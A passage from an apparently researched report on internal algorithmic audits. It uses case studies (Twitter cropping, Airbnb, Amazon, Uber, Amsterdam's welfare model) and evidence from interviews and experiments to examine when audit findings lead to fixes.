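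Software with no preference would choose each group about half the time, but with only 200 trials, chance could easily move the share to 43% or 57%. If the software really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of this size would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting that preference.

In September 2020 users began posting examples of Twitter's image previews favouring lighter-skinned people. The best known was a very long picture with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican Senate leader, at the other. The preview showed McConnell. One user ran a more systematic test of 92 pairs on a plain white background and found a preference for Black faces instead.

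### The second study

Twitter then had its own staff run a larger study. Yee and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point. The software chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. Twitter reported these results as differences of 8% and 4% from parity (an even split). The software chose white women over Black women 57% of the time, but white men over Black men only 52% of the time.

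Yee and colleagues also looked for causes. Scaling the photographs to the same height made no significant difference. But when they scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. They suspected that contrast was partly responsible, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds and lighter skin stands out against them. This would also explain the result of the user who chose a white background. They added that this explanation would not excuse the disparity.

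The software's design made small differences in score matter more. Suppose one face in a photograph scores 0.70 and another 0.69. The software always crops to the higher-scoring face, so everyone who shares that photograph gets the same crop, and the second person is cut from every preview.

### Two audits of the same complaint

Users had also complained that Twitter sometimes cropped photographs to show a woman's body instead of her face. Yee and colleagues found hardly any such crops, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported no evidence of "objectification bias". However, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, reported a great many crops of this kind.

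| | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 of men and 100 of women, from a celebrity collection | 336 of women at red-carpet events |
| Selection | Tall pictures with more than one eye-catching area | Tall, full-length pictures with logos in the background |
| Crops that missed the head or focused on the body | At most 3% for either gender | 41% |
| Explanation | Numbers on sports shirts, and badges | Logos and fashion accessories |

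The two teams largely agree on the cause. A wide crop shows only part of a tall photograph, and lettering on or beside the body can shift the crop away from the face. Their rates differ mainly because their photographs contained different amounts of lettering. Even among the red-carpet events, the rate ranged from 19% to 79%.

Neither rate applies to Twitter as a whole. Yee and colleagues' design was better for checking whether the software treated women differently from men, because Prabhu and colleagues included no men. But Prabhu and colleagues were better at finding the failure users had described, because they noticed the logos in the pictures users complained about and collected more pictures like them. They also ran the same photographs through cropping software from Google and Apple. Google's failed to include the whole face in three of the 336, and Apple's crops all centred on the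 face, so the failure was avoidable, at least on these pictures.

Twitter's announcement was too reassuring for a test of this size. Three failures in 100 photographs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 8.5%, even for photographs of the same kind. Yee and colleagues were more careful in their paper, calling the analysis preliminary.

Prabhu and colleagues also repeated the comparison of race and gender, using 500 pairs for each combination, laid out in the same long format as the Obama and McConnell picture. The algorithm chose white women over Black women 82% of the time, compared with 57% in Twitter's study. Both studies found a preference for white women, but its size depended on the pictures. Prabhu and colleagues warn that small changes to the lighting, background or proportions could alter the results so much that a tester could get almost any answer. Auditors can guard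 against this by committing to a set of test pictures before they see any results.

### What Twitter changed

In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its iOS and Android apps that showed photographs of standard proportions in full. By May, when it published the second study, it had released this version to everyone and added an accurate preview for people writing a tweet. Twitter concluded that people rather than an algorithm should decide how to crop a picture.

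The second study can't have been the only cause of the change, because Twitter had already promised in October 2020, while the study was still under way, to rely less on automatic cropping. The complaints probably started the change. The study mainly contributed an argument against simply rebalancing the model, because even if the model chose every group equally often, the person posting the picture still wouldn't decide how it was cropped.

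Twitter reported positive feedback on the new display but no measurements of how photographs appeared after the change. Standard photographs were now shown in full, so they had no crop to measure, but the change did not cover very long or wide pictures. The Obama and McConnell picture that made the problem famous was about five times as tall as it was wide, so the change may not have applied to it.

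Two of the study's three authors belonged to Twitter's machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk took over the company, Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 staff. Employees tweeted that the cuts had eliminated a team checking algorithms for bias, according to *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs as critics see a ‘lack of care’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022). VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter’s AI and ML layoffs matter* identifies it as the ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, and says all its members lost their jobs.

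### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has measured more than once whether guests of different races have different experiences. It commissioned a civil rights audit in 2016, after Black travellers had described hosts turning them away, often under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse, with help from the campaign group Color Of Change, to measure any such differences.

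Airbnb uses guests' perceived race, because hosts who discriminate act on what race a guest appears to be. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outside partner assigns a perceived race to each guest from their photograph and first name. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking these labels back to accounts. Airbnb also alters or removes unusual records that could identify a guest, such as the record of the only guest with eleven accepted requests and one rejection.

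This protection makes the measurements less precise. In simulations, the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect grew by up to 20%. Airbnb would need about 44% more data to offset a 20% increase (1.2² = 1.44). A company of its size can collect that much, but a small one might not be able to.

In 2022 Airbnb published its first results, from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. It measured the booking success rate, the share of requests that end in a confirmed reservation. The widest gap was between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares those figures with those for 2023. The last row below is calculated from the update's figures.

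| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Black guests' failure rate ÷ white guests' failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb chose to publish the gap between Black and white guests' booking failure rates in percentage points rather than in relative terms. That gap did nearly halve between 2021 and 2023, but failed bookings became less common for everyone, so the relative gap shrank less. A Black guest's request was 46% more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021 and still 37% more likely in 2023.

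In between, Airbnb let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval, and made pending requests more prominent so that hosts ignored fewer of them. It also made it easier for people travelling with the person who booked to receive reviews, because guests with reviews succeed in booking more often and Black guests had fewer reviews. Since 2018, Airbnb had also hidden guests' photographs until hosts accepted the booking. This more obvious remedy had achieved less, closing about a fifth of the gap at the time.

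The improvement is progress for guests, but it is hard to say how much of it Project Lighthouse caused. Airbnb credits "a number of factors" and does not report the effect of each change. It had no comparison group, such as similar guests who kept the old version of the site, and travel changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023. The two reports also give different 2021 baseline success rates for guests perceived as Latino or Hispanic, 94.4% in the first and 93.4% in the second, and the second does not explain the difference. This does not affect the gap between Black and white guests.

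Airbnb has since applied the method more widely. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes general checks on how much information the anonymisation destroys. The company now uses these checks instead of building a new simulation for each part of the product it measures.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team at Amazon began developing software in 2014 that ranked job applicants by giving them between one and five stars. His Reuters article relies on five people familiar with the project.

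By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting software did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*).

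Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool that was biased against women. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters report, notes that the tool was also producing results almost at random. A company has little reason to keep a hiring tool that can't identify good applicants. The case is often cited as an example of a company cancelling a product because of bias, but it doesn't show what Amazon would have done if the tool had been accurate and biased. There is also no public measurement of whether women's chances improved after the project ended.

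### Facebook and Uber

In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed ranking to favour posts that provoked comments and reshares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, that the company's researchers had found misinformation and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed that the ranking stop boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects. But Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if that meant people would interact much less.

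Uber's research on sexual assault followed a similar course. The Star's *Uber’s festering sexual assault problem* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on sealed court records and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. Uber's data scientists were studying assaults by 2016. The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* reports that a year later they found incidents were 12 times more likely if a driver had previous reports of sexual misconduct. Uber still let many drivers with such records keep driving.

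Uber also built a tool that scores the risk of each possible pairing of driver and passenger, so that its software can choose a safer one. In a test in Los Angeles in 2018, the tool "correctly anticipated 15%" of sexual assaults. That figure means little without the share of trips that the tool flagged, because flagging 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of assaults. Uber had introduced the tool across the United States by 2022, but according to an internal document from 2024, the system still sent out trips it had identified as high-risk.

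Uber can reasonably defend not blocking those trips. Between 2017 and 2022, passengers and drivers reported sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 of 6.3 billion American trips, or about 1 in 16,000. Uber says that about three-quarters of the reports concerned less serious behaviour, such as flirting. If the tool flagged the riskiest 1% of trips, and these accounted for 15% of the reports, only about 1 flagged trip in 1,000 would lead to a report. Uber's head of safety for the Americas argues that blocking every late-night trip from a bar would leave many people stranded.

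But Uber had less drastic options. A 2017 presentation found that cameras in cars would be feasible and cost-effective and would make misconduct less likely. Uber decided not to require them, partly because it wanted to keep treating drivers as independent contractors, though it also cites privacy and practical problems. Uber also found that matching female passengers with female drivers made trips much safer. It first offered a version of this in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but did not announce American tests until July 2025.

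Nilles (2025) replied to the investigation in *Uber's record on safety is clear* and said that the scoring tool had helped reduce the rate of reported assault and misconduct by 10%. Nilles does not explain how Uber separated the tool's effect from that of other changes. Nilles also presents the 10% as part of a 44% fall between 2017 and 2022, but that fall was in serious assaults, a much narrower category than the reports covered by the 10%.

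One of the tool's scores later became evidence in court. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona awarded $8.5 million to a passenger who said her driver had raped her in 2023. The tool had rated the trip 0.81 out of 1, according to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026). Such incidents are so rare that the score can hardly have meant an 81% chance of an assault. The jury held Uber responsible for the driver's actions. But it rejected claims that the company had been negligent or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026).

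### A correction that did not last

Amsterdam's city government took more precautions than most companies do when it developed Smart Check, a system meant to select welfare applications for investigation, and it measured the result. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using data that the city released after a public records request.

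The city decided in advance to measure fairness by whether wrongful investigations fell equally on different groups. In May 2022 its analysts found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They also tested the human caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

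The analysts corrected the model by changing how much weight it gave to different applicants in its training data. In the next tests, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often and was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The consulting firm Deloitte was among those that approved the project. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed it throughout.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model and had caseworkers review them too. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction, against Dutch people and women. Chance may explain some of the reversal, because the measure of bias counts only the wrongly flagged applicants in each group, a fraction of the total. The model also flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The journalists also found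 that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had never checked for.

Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The live trial succeeded as an audit, because it revealed faults the earlier tests had missed, and did so before the city came to depend on the model. But applicants went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

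### Which audits the public hears about

These cases can't show how often companies act on what they find. Twitter and Airbnb published their own results, and both had improvements to announce. Insiders revealed what happened at Amazon and Facebook, lawsuits exposed Uber's research, and journalists had to request Amsterdam's data. Laura Murphy, the civil rights adviser who led Airbnb's 2016 audit, says companies too often find discrimination and want to "bury" it. She still advises Airbnb, so she has a reason to praise its openness, but she has also seen such decisions first-hand.

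Public cases could give a misleading estimate of how often companies fix the faults they find, because fixed and ignored faults may not be publicised at the same rate. Suppose 100 internal audits each find a serious fault, and the companies fix 50 and ignore 50. If companies publish ten of the fixes and insiders leak two of the ignored findings, 83% of the publicly known faults will have been fixed. If companies publish two fixes and insiders leak ten ignored findings, the figure will be 17%.

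Some audits are unlikely to become public. When a team finds a fault and repairs it before launch, outsiders have nothing to complain about, and the company may see no reason to mention it. Audits that wrongly find no fault are just as hard to see. Twitter, for example, described its first test only after users had posted pictures that seemed to contradict the result.

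## Why are some findings acted on and others shelved?

An audit can uncover a serious fault and still change nothing. Suppose the auditors of the ranking tool report that a career break pushes 18% of shortlisted applicants out of the top twenty, although the employer had set a limit of 2%. Five steps lead from that finding to a fix:

| Step | For the ranking tool | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
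| A named owner | The head of the data team, with staff and money to retrain the model | Each team assumes that another will do it |
| A deadline | Before the next release | The work waits behind new features |
| Authority to delay a launch | A committee holds back the release while the finding is open | The employer launches and promises to fix the fault later |
| A retest | The auditors repeat the test and add applications the data team hasn't seen | The team closes the finding because it changed something |
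| A report to someone who does not gain from the launch | The board's audit committee learns whether the retest passed | The product's managers decide that the result is good enough |

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers report findings to management and the board with a due date, and close none without evidence. Some companies already track their findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) draws on four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, one of whom tracks findings through tickets, a governance platform and quarterly reports. But a ticket can stay open for years if nobody has to act on it.

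A small cybersecurity study suggests that a report may achieve little by itself. For *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), researchers scanned 129 organisations for security flaws, emailed reports to some of them, and scanned again eight months later. About half of the serious flaws had gone, whether or not the organisation had received a report. The two groups contained only 44 and 35 flaws, which gives the difference between them a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

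### Launch dates and late audits

Most of the direct evidence about algorithms comes from interviews. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The staff found product teams friendly but rarely had the authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled time and money, so if a review found that a dataset needed new labels, the ethics staff might have to persuade the product team to pay for them. One former employee said that no vice-president would defend the ethics team for obstructing a launch.

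Teams also tended to ask for a review late, for example after training the model. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because their suggestions could then change the product's direction without wasting months of work.

The same problem appears in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) based on interviews with 17 people in China. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. One contractor said that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team paused the sensors that fed a weather prediction system. Leaders first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw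 because it lay in the system's basic design.

These are individual accounts, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience. But the complaint is common in research on practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many also described leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. These figures don't measure how many companies have the problem.

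### Findings that nobody owns

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone on their initiatives, and 11 volunteered their time outside their official jobs. One said that new concerns ran into the question "Whose job is this?" Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some staff got attention by asking managers what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica, known for investigating algorithms, found out.

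A product team may not think it has a problem to fix. A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because such issues "rarely surface" in a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers who shadowed meetings and held five interviews at one organisation concluded that overcoming project teams' reluctance to use its review tools mattered more than improving the tools.

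A finding can lose its owner when a company reorganises. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, later led the Twitter ethics team that was eliminated in the 2022 layoffs.

Organisations still need to coordinate once they know how to fix a problem. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of research on security flaws, describes specialists and developers misunderstanding each other about how urgent a flaw is. Companies also struggle to schedule known fixes, because their lists of systems are incomplete and some systems can't easily go offline. An employer that runs copies of the ranking tool in several departments could have the same problems.

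### Findings without a threshold

When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no agreed answer. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews, reports the same lack of standard definitions and measures, and finds that teams often put delivery deadlines, missing features and model performance ahead of fairness.

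Without a threshold, the launch is more likely to go ahead, because the product team already has precise targets for revenue or users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. If the employer had not set its 2% limit in advance, the data team could likewise have asked the auditors to prove that an 18% drop hurts the business.

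But a threshold helps only with questions that can be answered by measurement. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described products for which the right decision was not to use AI at all. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading measures were more dangerous than missing ones.

### Missing records

*Feeling fixes* (Keyes and Austin, 2022) is a first-person account of auditing a face dataset. Researchers at an American university had built the dataset from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people documented their transitions. Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, worked from outside the university, so their difficulties may differ from those of internal auditors.

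Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 emails through a public records request. The university had lost most of the correspondence from before 2014 when it changed computer systems, and its ethics board had no record of the project. The dataset's creators had told journalists that they stopped sharing it in 2014, but Keyes and Austin found the video files still online, without a password, in April 2021.

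The university had also approved 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said nobody had asked them to delete their copies. So nobody had retested the announced fix, and nobody was responsible for the copies. Keyes and Austin call audits "toothless" as currently conceived, because they set out duties for auditors but not for the many other people who hold the data and records. An employee doing such an audit would have better access to colleagues and files, but most companies are not subject to public records laws that would make them keep or release anything.

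### The auditor's career

Staff who raise findings can put their own jobs at risk. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to be the one to discover a fault near a launch, with no protection if he reported it. The problem resembles the undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, but those employees at least acted for a regulator. Less dramatically, volunteers in the 2019 interviews didn't know how to present the work in their performance reviews.

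The most worried people may be missing from these studies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. But people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk.

Conditions have improved since the earliest interviews. Deng and colleagues find more dedicated roles, internal audits and standard documentation in studies published since 2023, and some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, while 106 relied at least partly on interviews. The studies are therefore good evidence that companies have more procedures, but much weaker evidence that those companies fix more faults.

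### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that an audit may do harm if a company can publicise it without acting on it. They warn that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance and even excuse the harms it was meant to reduce.

HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the audit's scope and the auditors' independence, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue commissioned the audit and set its scope. HireVue announced an end to its analysis of applicants' faces only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

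Facebook's civil rights audit shows that even a tough audit can also leave a company free to choose which findings to act on. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy. The final report, published in July 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent, but object that nothing obliged Facebook to change. Murphy later defended the audit, saying it had important, tangible results. It covered Facebook's policies more than its algorithms, but an algorithmic audit with no binding follow-up would leave a company the same choice.

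### What the proposed remedies would repair

Critics and defenders of audits have suggested several remedies, but each improves only some of the steps between a finding and a fix. Suppose a fix requires all five steps, and each step works 80% of the time. If the steps fail independently, about 33% of findings lead to a fix (0.8^5). Making one step perfect raises that to only 41% (0.8^4).

Published criteria supply the missing threshold. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its framework before using it on nine government algorithms, and only three passed, so public criteria need not be a formality. Publishing criteria also makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering measure afterwards. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for acting on a finding or set a deadline, and companies may do no more than the criteria require. An engineer quoted in *Organization Matters* said their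 company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would pursue only the worst.

Reporting a finding to the board bypasses the managers whose targets depend on launching the system. It also lets people who can replace those managers see when a deadline for a fix is missed. But directors are only partly disinterested, because they want the company to make money too. They also depend on what the auditors managed to find, and a quarterly report may reach them after the launch.

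Legal or contractual protection for staff who speak up makes it more likely that a finding is reported, but it does not ensure that the company acts on it. The protection should cover the people under audit as well as the auditors, because an engineer who fears punishment has a reason to hide a fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of largely automated AI research, includes such protection for audited staff.

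Outsiders who check the internal auditors' work can fix problems in the retest and the final report. Goodman and Trehu point to financial auditing, where independent auditors can be liable to third parties for missing a misstatement. They also note that Congress created a body to oversee audits after the energy company Enron collapsed. Outsiders do less good if the company chooses them and limits what they see, as HireVue did. The testers in China whose superiors wanted the defenders to win were also outsiders, working as contractors.

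None of these remedies gives anyone the power to delay a launch. This is probably the most important gap, because companies most often shelve findings to meet a launch date. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews wanted a veto that nobody could overrule. Under the three lines model, internal auditors can't hold this veto because they don't make management decisions. A company could give it to a separate committee, or decide in advance that no product may launch with a serious finding unresolved.

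*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes weaker and stronger ways for a company to respond after outsiders review whether it follows its own safety rules. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. The paper also suggests that the company could first select the findings it agrees with. This would protect it from mistaken findings, but would let the people who want to launch decide which findings count.

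An absolute veto has the opposite fault, because nobody could overrule it even if the finding behind it was a false alarm. *Comprehension Audits* suggests a better approach, letting the audited team or its managers appeal to a review board. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal unless the team fixes the problem, so management can't launch the system just by disputing the finding.

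## Do audits improve outcomes across many organisations?

Nobody has shown whether internal audits improve algorithmic systems across many organisations. The direct evidence covers how many organisations test their systems, what reduces bias in programmers' work, and what happened when a city made audits compulsory. Researchers have measured the effects of auditing more carefully in medicine and environmental regulation, but those results apply to algorithms only by analogy.

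### What would count as evidence

Researchers would need to measure the same outcome in organisations that audited their systems and in others that didn't, before and after the audits. For the ranking tool, they could add a career break to past applications at many employers and count how many drop off the shortlist. The invented results below come from two rounds of this test, a year apart:

| | Before | After | Change |
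|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that carried out an audit | 18% | 8% | −10 points |
| Employers that did not | 17% | 12% | −5 points |

effect of the audits = −10 − (−5) = −5 percentage points

The other employers improved by five points without an audit, perhaps because a supplier released a better version of the software. An employer that looked only at its own results would miss this and credit its audit with the full ten points.

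The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are similar. Employers that choose to audit may have more engineers and more cautious managers, and might have improved faster even without an audit. Some may also audit because of a sudden run of complaints. If the complaints were partly bad luck, the next results will probably look better even if nobody fixes anything. Choosing at random who gets an audit addresses both problems, and a company with many systems could do this on its own by auditing them in random order.

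Someone other than the auditors should measure the outcome, in the same way for organisations with and without audits. The number of known faults is a poor measure because auditors look for faults that unaudited organisations never notice. An organisation with a good audit team could therefore have more known faults but a safer system.

A study comparing audited and unaudited systems would have to be large. If half of all systems had a serious fault and audits cut that to 40%, researchers would need nearly 400 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

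No published study of internal algorithm audits appears to come close to showing whether they improve outcomes across many organisations. *Actionable Auditing* has the nearest thing to a comparison group, but it covered only five companies. The researchers had no earlier results for the two companies that outsiders had not audited before, so they couldn't tell whether those two had also improved.

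In a broader review, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government and other fields, and concluded that audits seldom led to a product change, a recall or a new rule. This helps correct the impression given by the famous cases, but outsiders can't see every change a company makes, and some of the papers proposed or criticised audit methods rather than auditing a product.

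### How many organisations test their systems

There is no reliable count of how many organisations audit their AI. Consultancies and software vendors publish surveys on AI governance, but many of them sell the service they are asking about. They can present a low figure as evidence of unmet need or a high one as evidence that other organisations are already buying. Respondents are often customers or people with an interest in the subject, and they may decide for themselves what "audit" means, so their answers could cover anything from a full SMACTR review to a supplier's brochure. A survey that doesn't publish its questions and response rate is of almost no use for estimating how common audits are.

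There are better figures for American hospitals, because their trade association surveys them every year. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals about 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test.

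These figures are about real algorithms, but a local test is only one part of an audit, and a hospital could answer yes after a single check. The survey also has no information on whether patients did better at hospitals that tested. Simply comparing patient outcomes would be misleading, because the hospitals that test more also have more money.

### What inspectors found in government agencies

Inspectors can ask for records instead of relying on survey answers. The inspector general who oversees the IRS, the American tax agency, did this for a report dated 24 September 2026, which Targeted News Service lists as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data for the agency's AI uses. According to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, one of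 the five cases had documents describing how staff tested it, and the other four had none.

Someone may have run the tests without documenting them, but nobody can check tests that left no record. Also, even if the inspectors had picked these five cases at random from a much larger group, the share of that group without documents could be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%.

Managers at the IRS had not made better records a priority, though they accepted that these would probably improve their decisions about risk. The agency agreed to standardise its data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems already in use. These assessments can still lead the agency to change or withdraw a system, but they come too late to inform the decision to launch it.

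The IRS may not know about all the AI uses it would have to assess. GAO found 126 active uses in the agency's inventory in June 2025 but judged the list incomplete. It also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

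An agency with a backlog of systems to audit could use it to test whether audits reduce serious faults. If the IRS randomly chose 63 of the 126 systems to audit first, it could compare them with the 63 still waiting. With groups that small, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more in the share of systems with serious faults, so several agencies would have to pool their results to detect smaller differences.

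Other reviews describe similar gaps between policy and practice. The Department of Agriculture missed the April 2026 deadline to put minimum risk practices in place for its critical AI systems, according to MeriTalk. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends that the department assess the risks of AI technologies before allowing them on its network. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, inspectors partly attributed weak control of AI chat tools to leaders who wanted fewer barriers to innovation, FedScoop reports.

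Thomas DiNapoli, New York's state comptroller, found that none of the state agencies he reviewed had regularly audited its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability. The motor vehicles department had its own oversight policy but exempted its facial recognition system. BABL AI sells audits, but its article *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, which reports these findings, summarises his official review. DiNapoli also found that New York City's own risk assessments were partly voluntary. City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented his 2023 recommendations.

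Inspectors don't choose agencies at random and may go where they expect trouble, so these reviews can't show how common missed assessments are across government as a whole. They are good evidence that a written requirement often doesn't lead to an assessment. Companies may do better or worse, but few have an inspector general who can demand files and publish the findings.

### An experiment with 400 programmers

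The strongest direct evidence on reducing bias comes from an experiment that did not involve an audit. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Each engineer built a model and applied it to the same 20,000 people. The researchers had these people's real scores, so they could measure the errors directly. They could also change only a person's gender in the data and see whether the prediction changed.

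The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first got training data with realistic gaps in who it covered, much as hiring records leave out people who weren't hired. The second got data without those gaps. The third got the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder, plus a plain guide to correcting the problem.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data also worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Female engineers, engineers from minorities and those who scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased code than the others.

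The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little about bias. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here, bias is the amount by which predictions are too high or too low on average, and variance measures how much they scatter. If a model's predictions for women are on average 5 points too low and scatter with a standard deviation of 10, the average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. An engineer who takes more care might reduce the scatter to 7, which cuts the error to 25 + 49 = 74. An employer that tracked only overall accuracy would then think the reminder had worked, even though the model's predictions for women are still 5 points too low on average.

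Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues' results give auditors a reason to examine the training data first, and to retest the model after giving advice instead of assuming that the engineers used it.

About 80% of the participants were doing a graded assignment on a training course, and the rest were freelancers. None had a product manager or a launch date, and none received a finding about their own model. The result about data probably carries over to company teams, since a professional engineer can't easily correct for people who are missing from the records either. The results about reminders and advice are less certain to carry over, because a company can order its staff to follow the advice.

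In a separate experiment, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly showed business decision-makers different arguments about fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with the existing process had the opposite effect. A cancelled product is therefore poor evidence that an audit succeeded unless someone has also tested its replacement, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

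### New York City's compulsory audits

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to audit their systems and whether to publish the results. Since July 2023, however, New York City's Local Law 144 has formally required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

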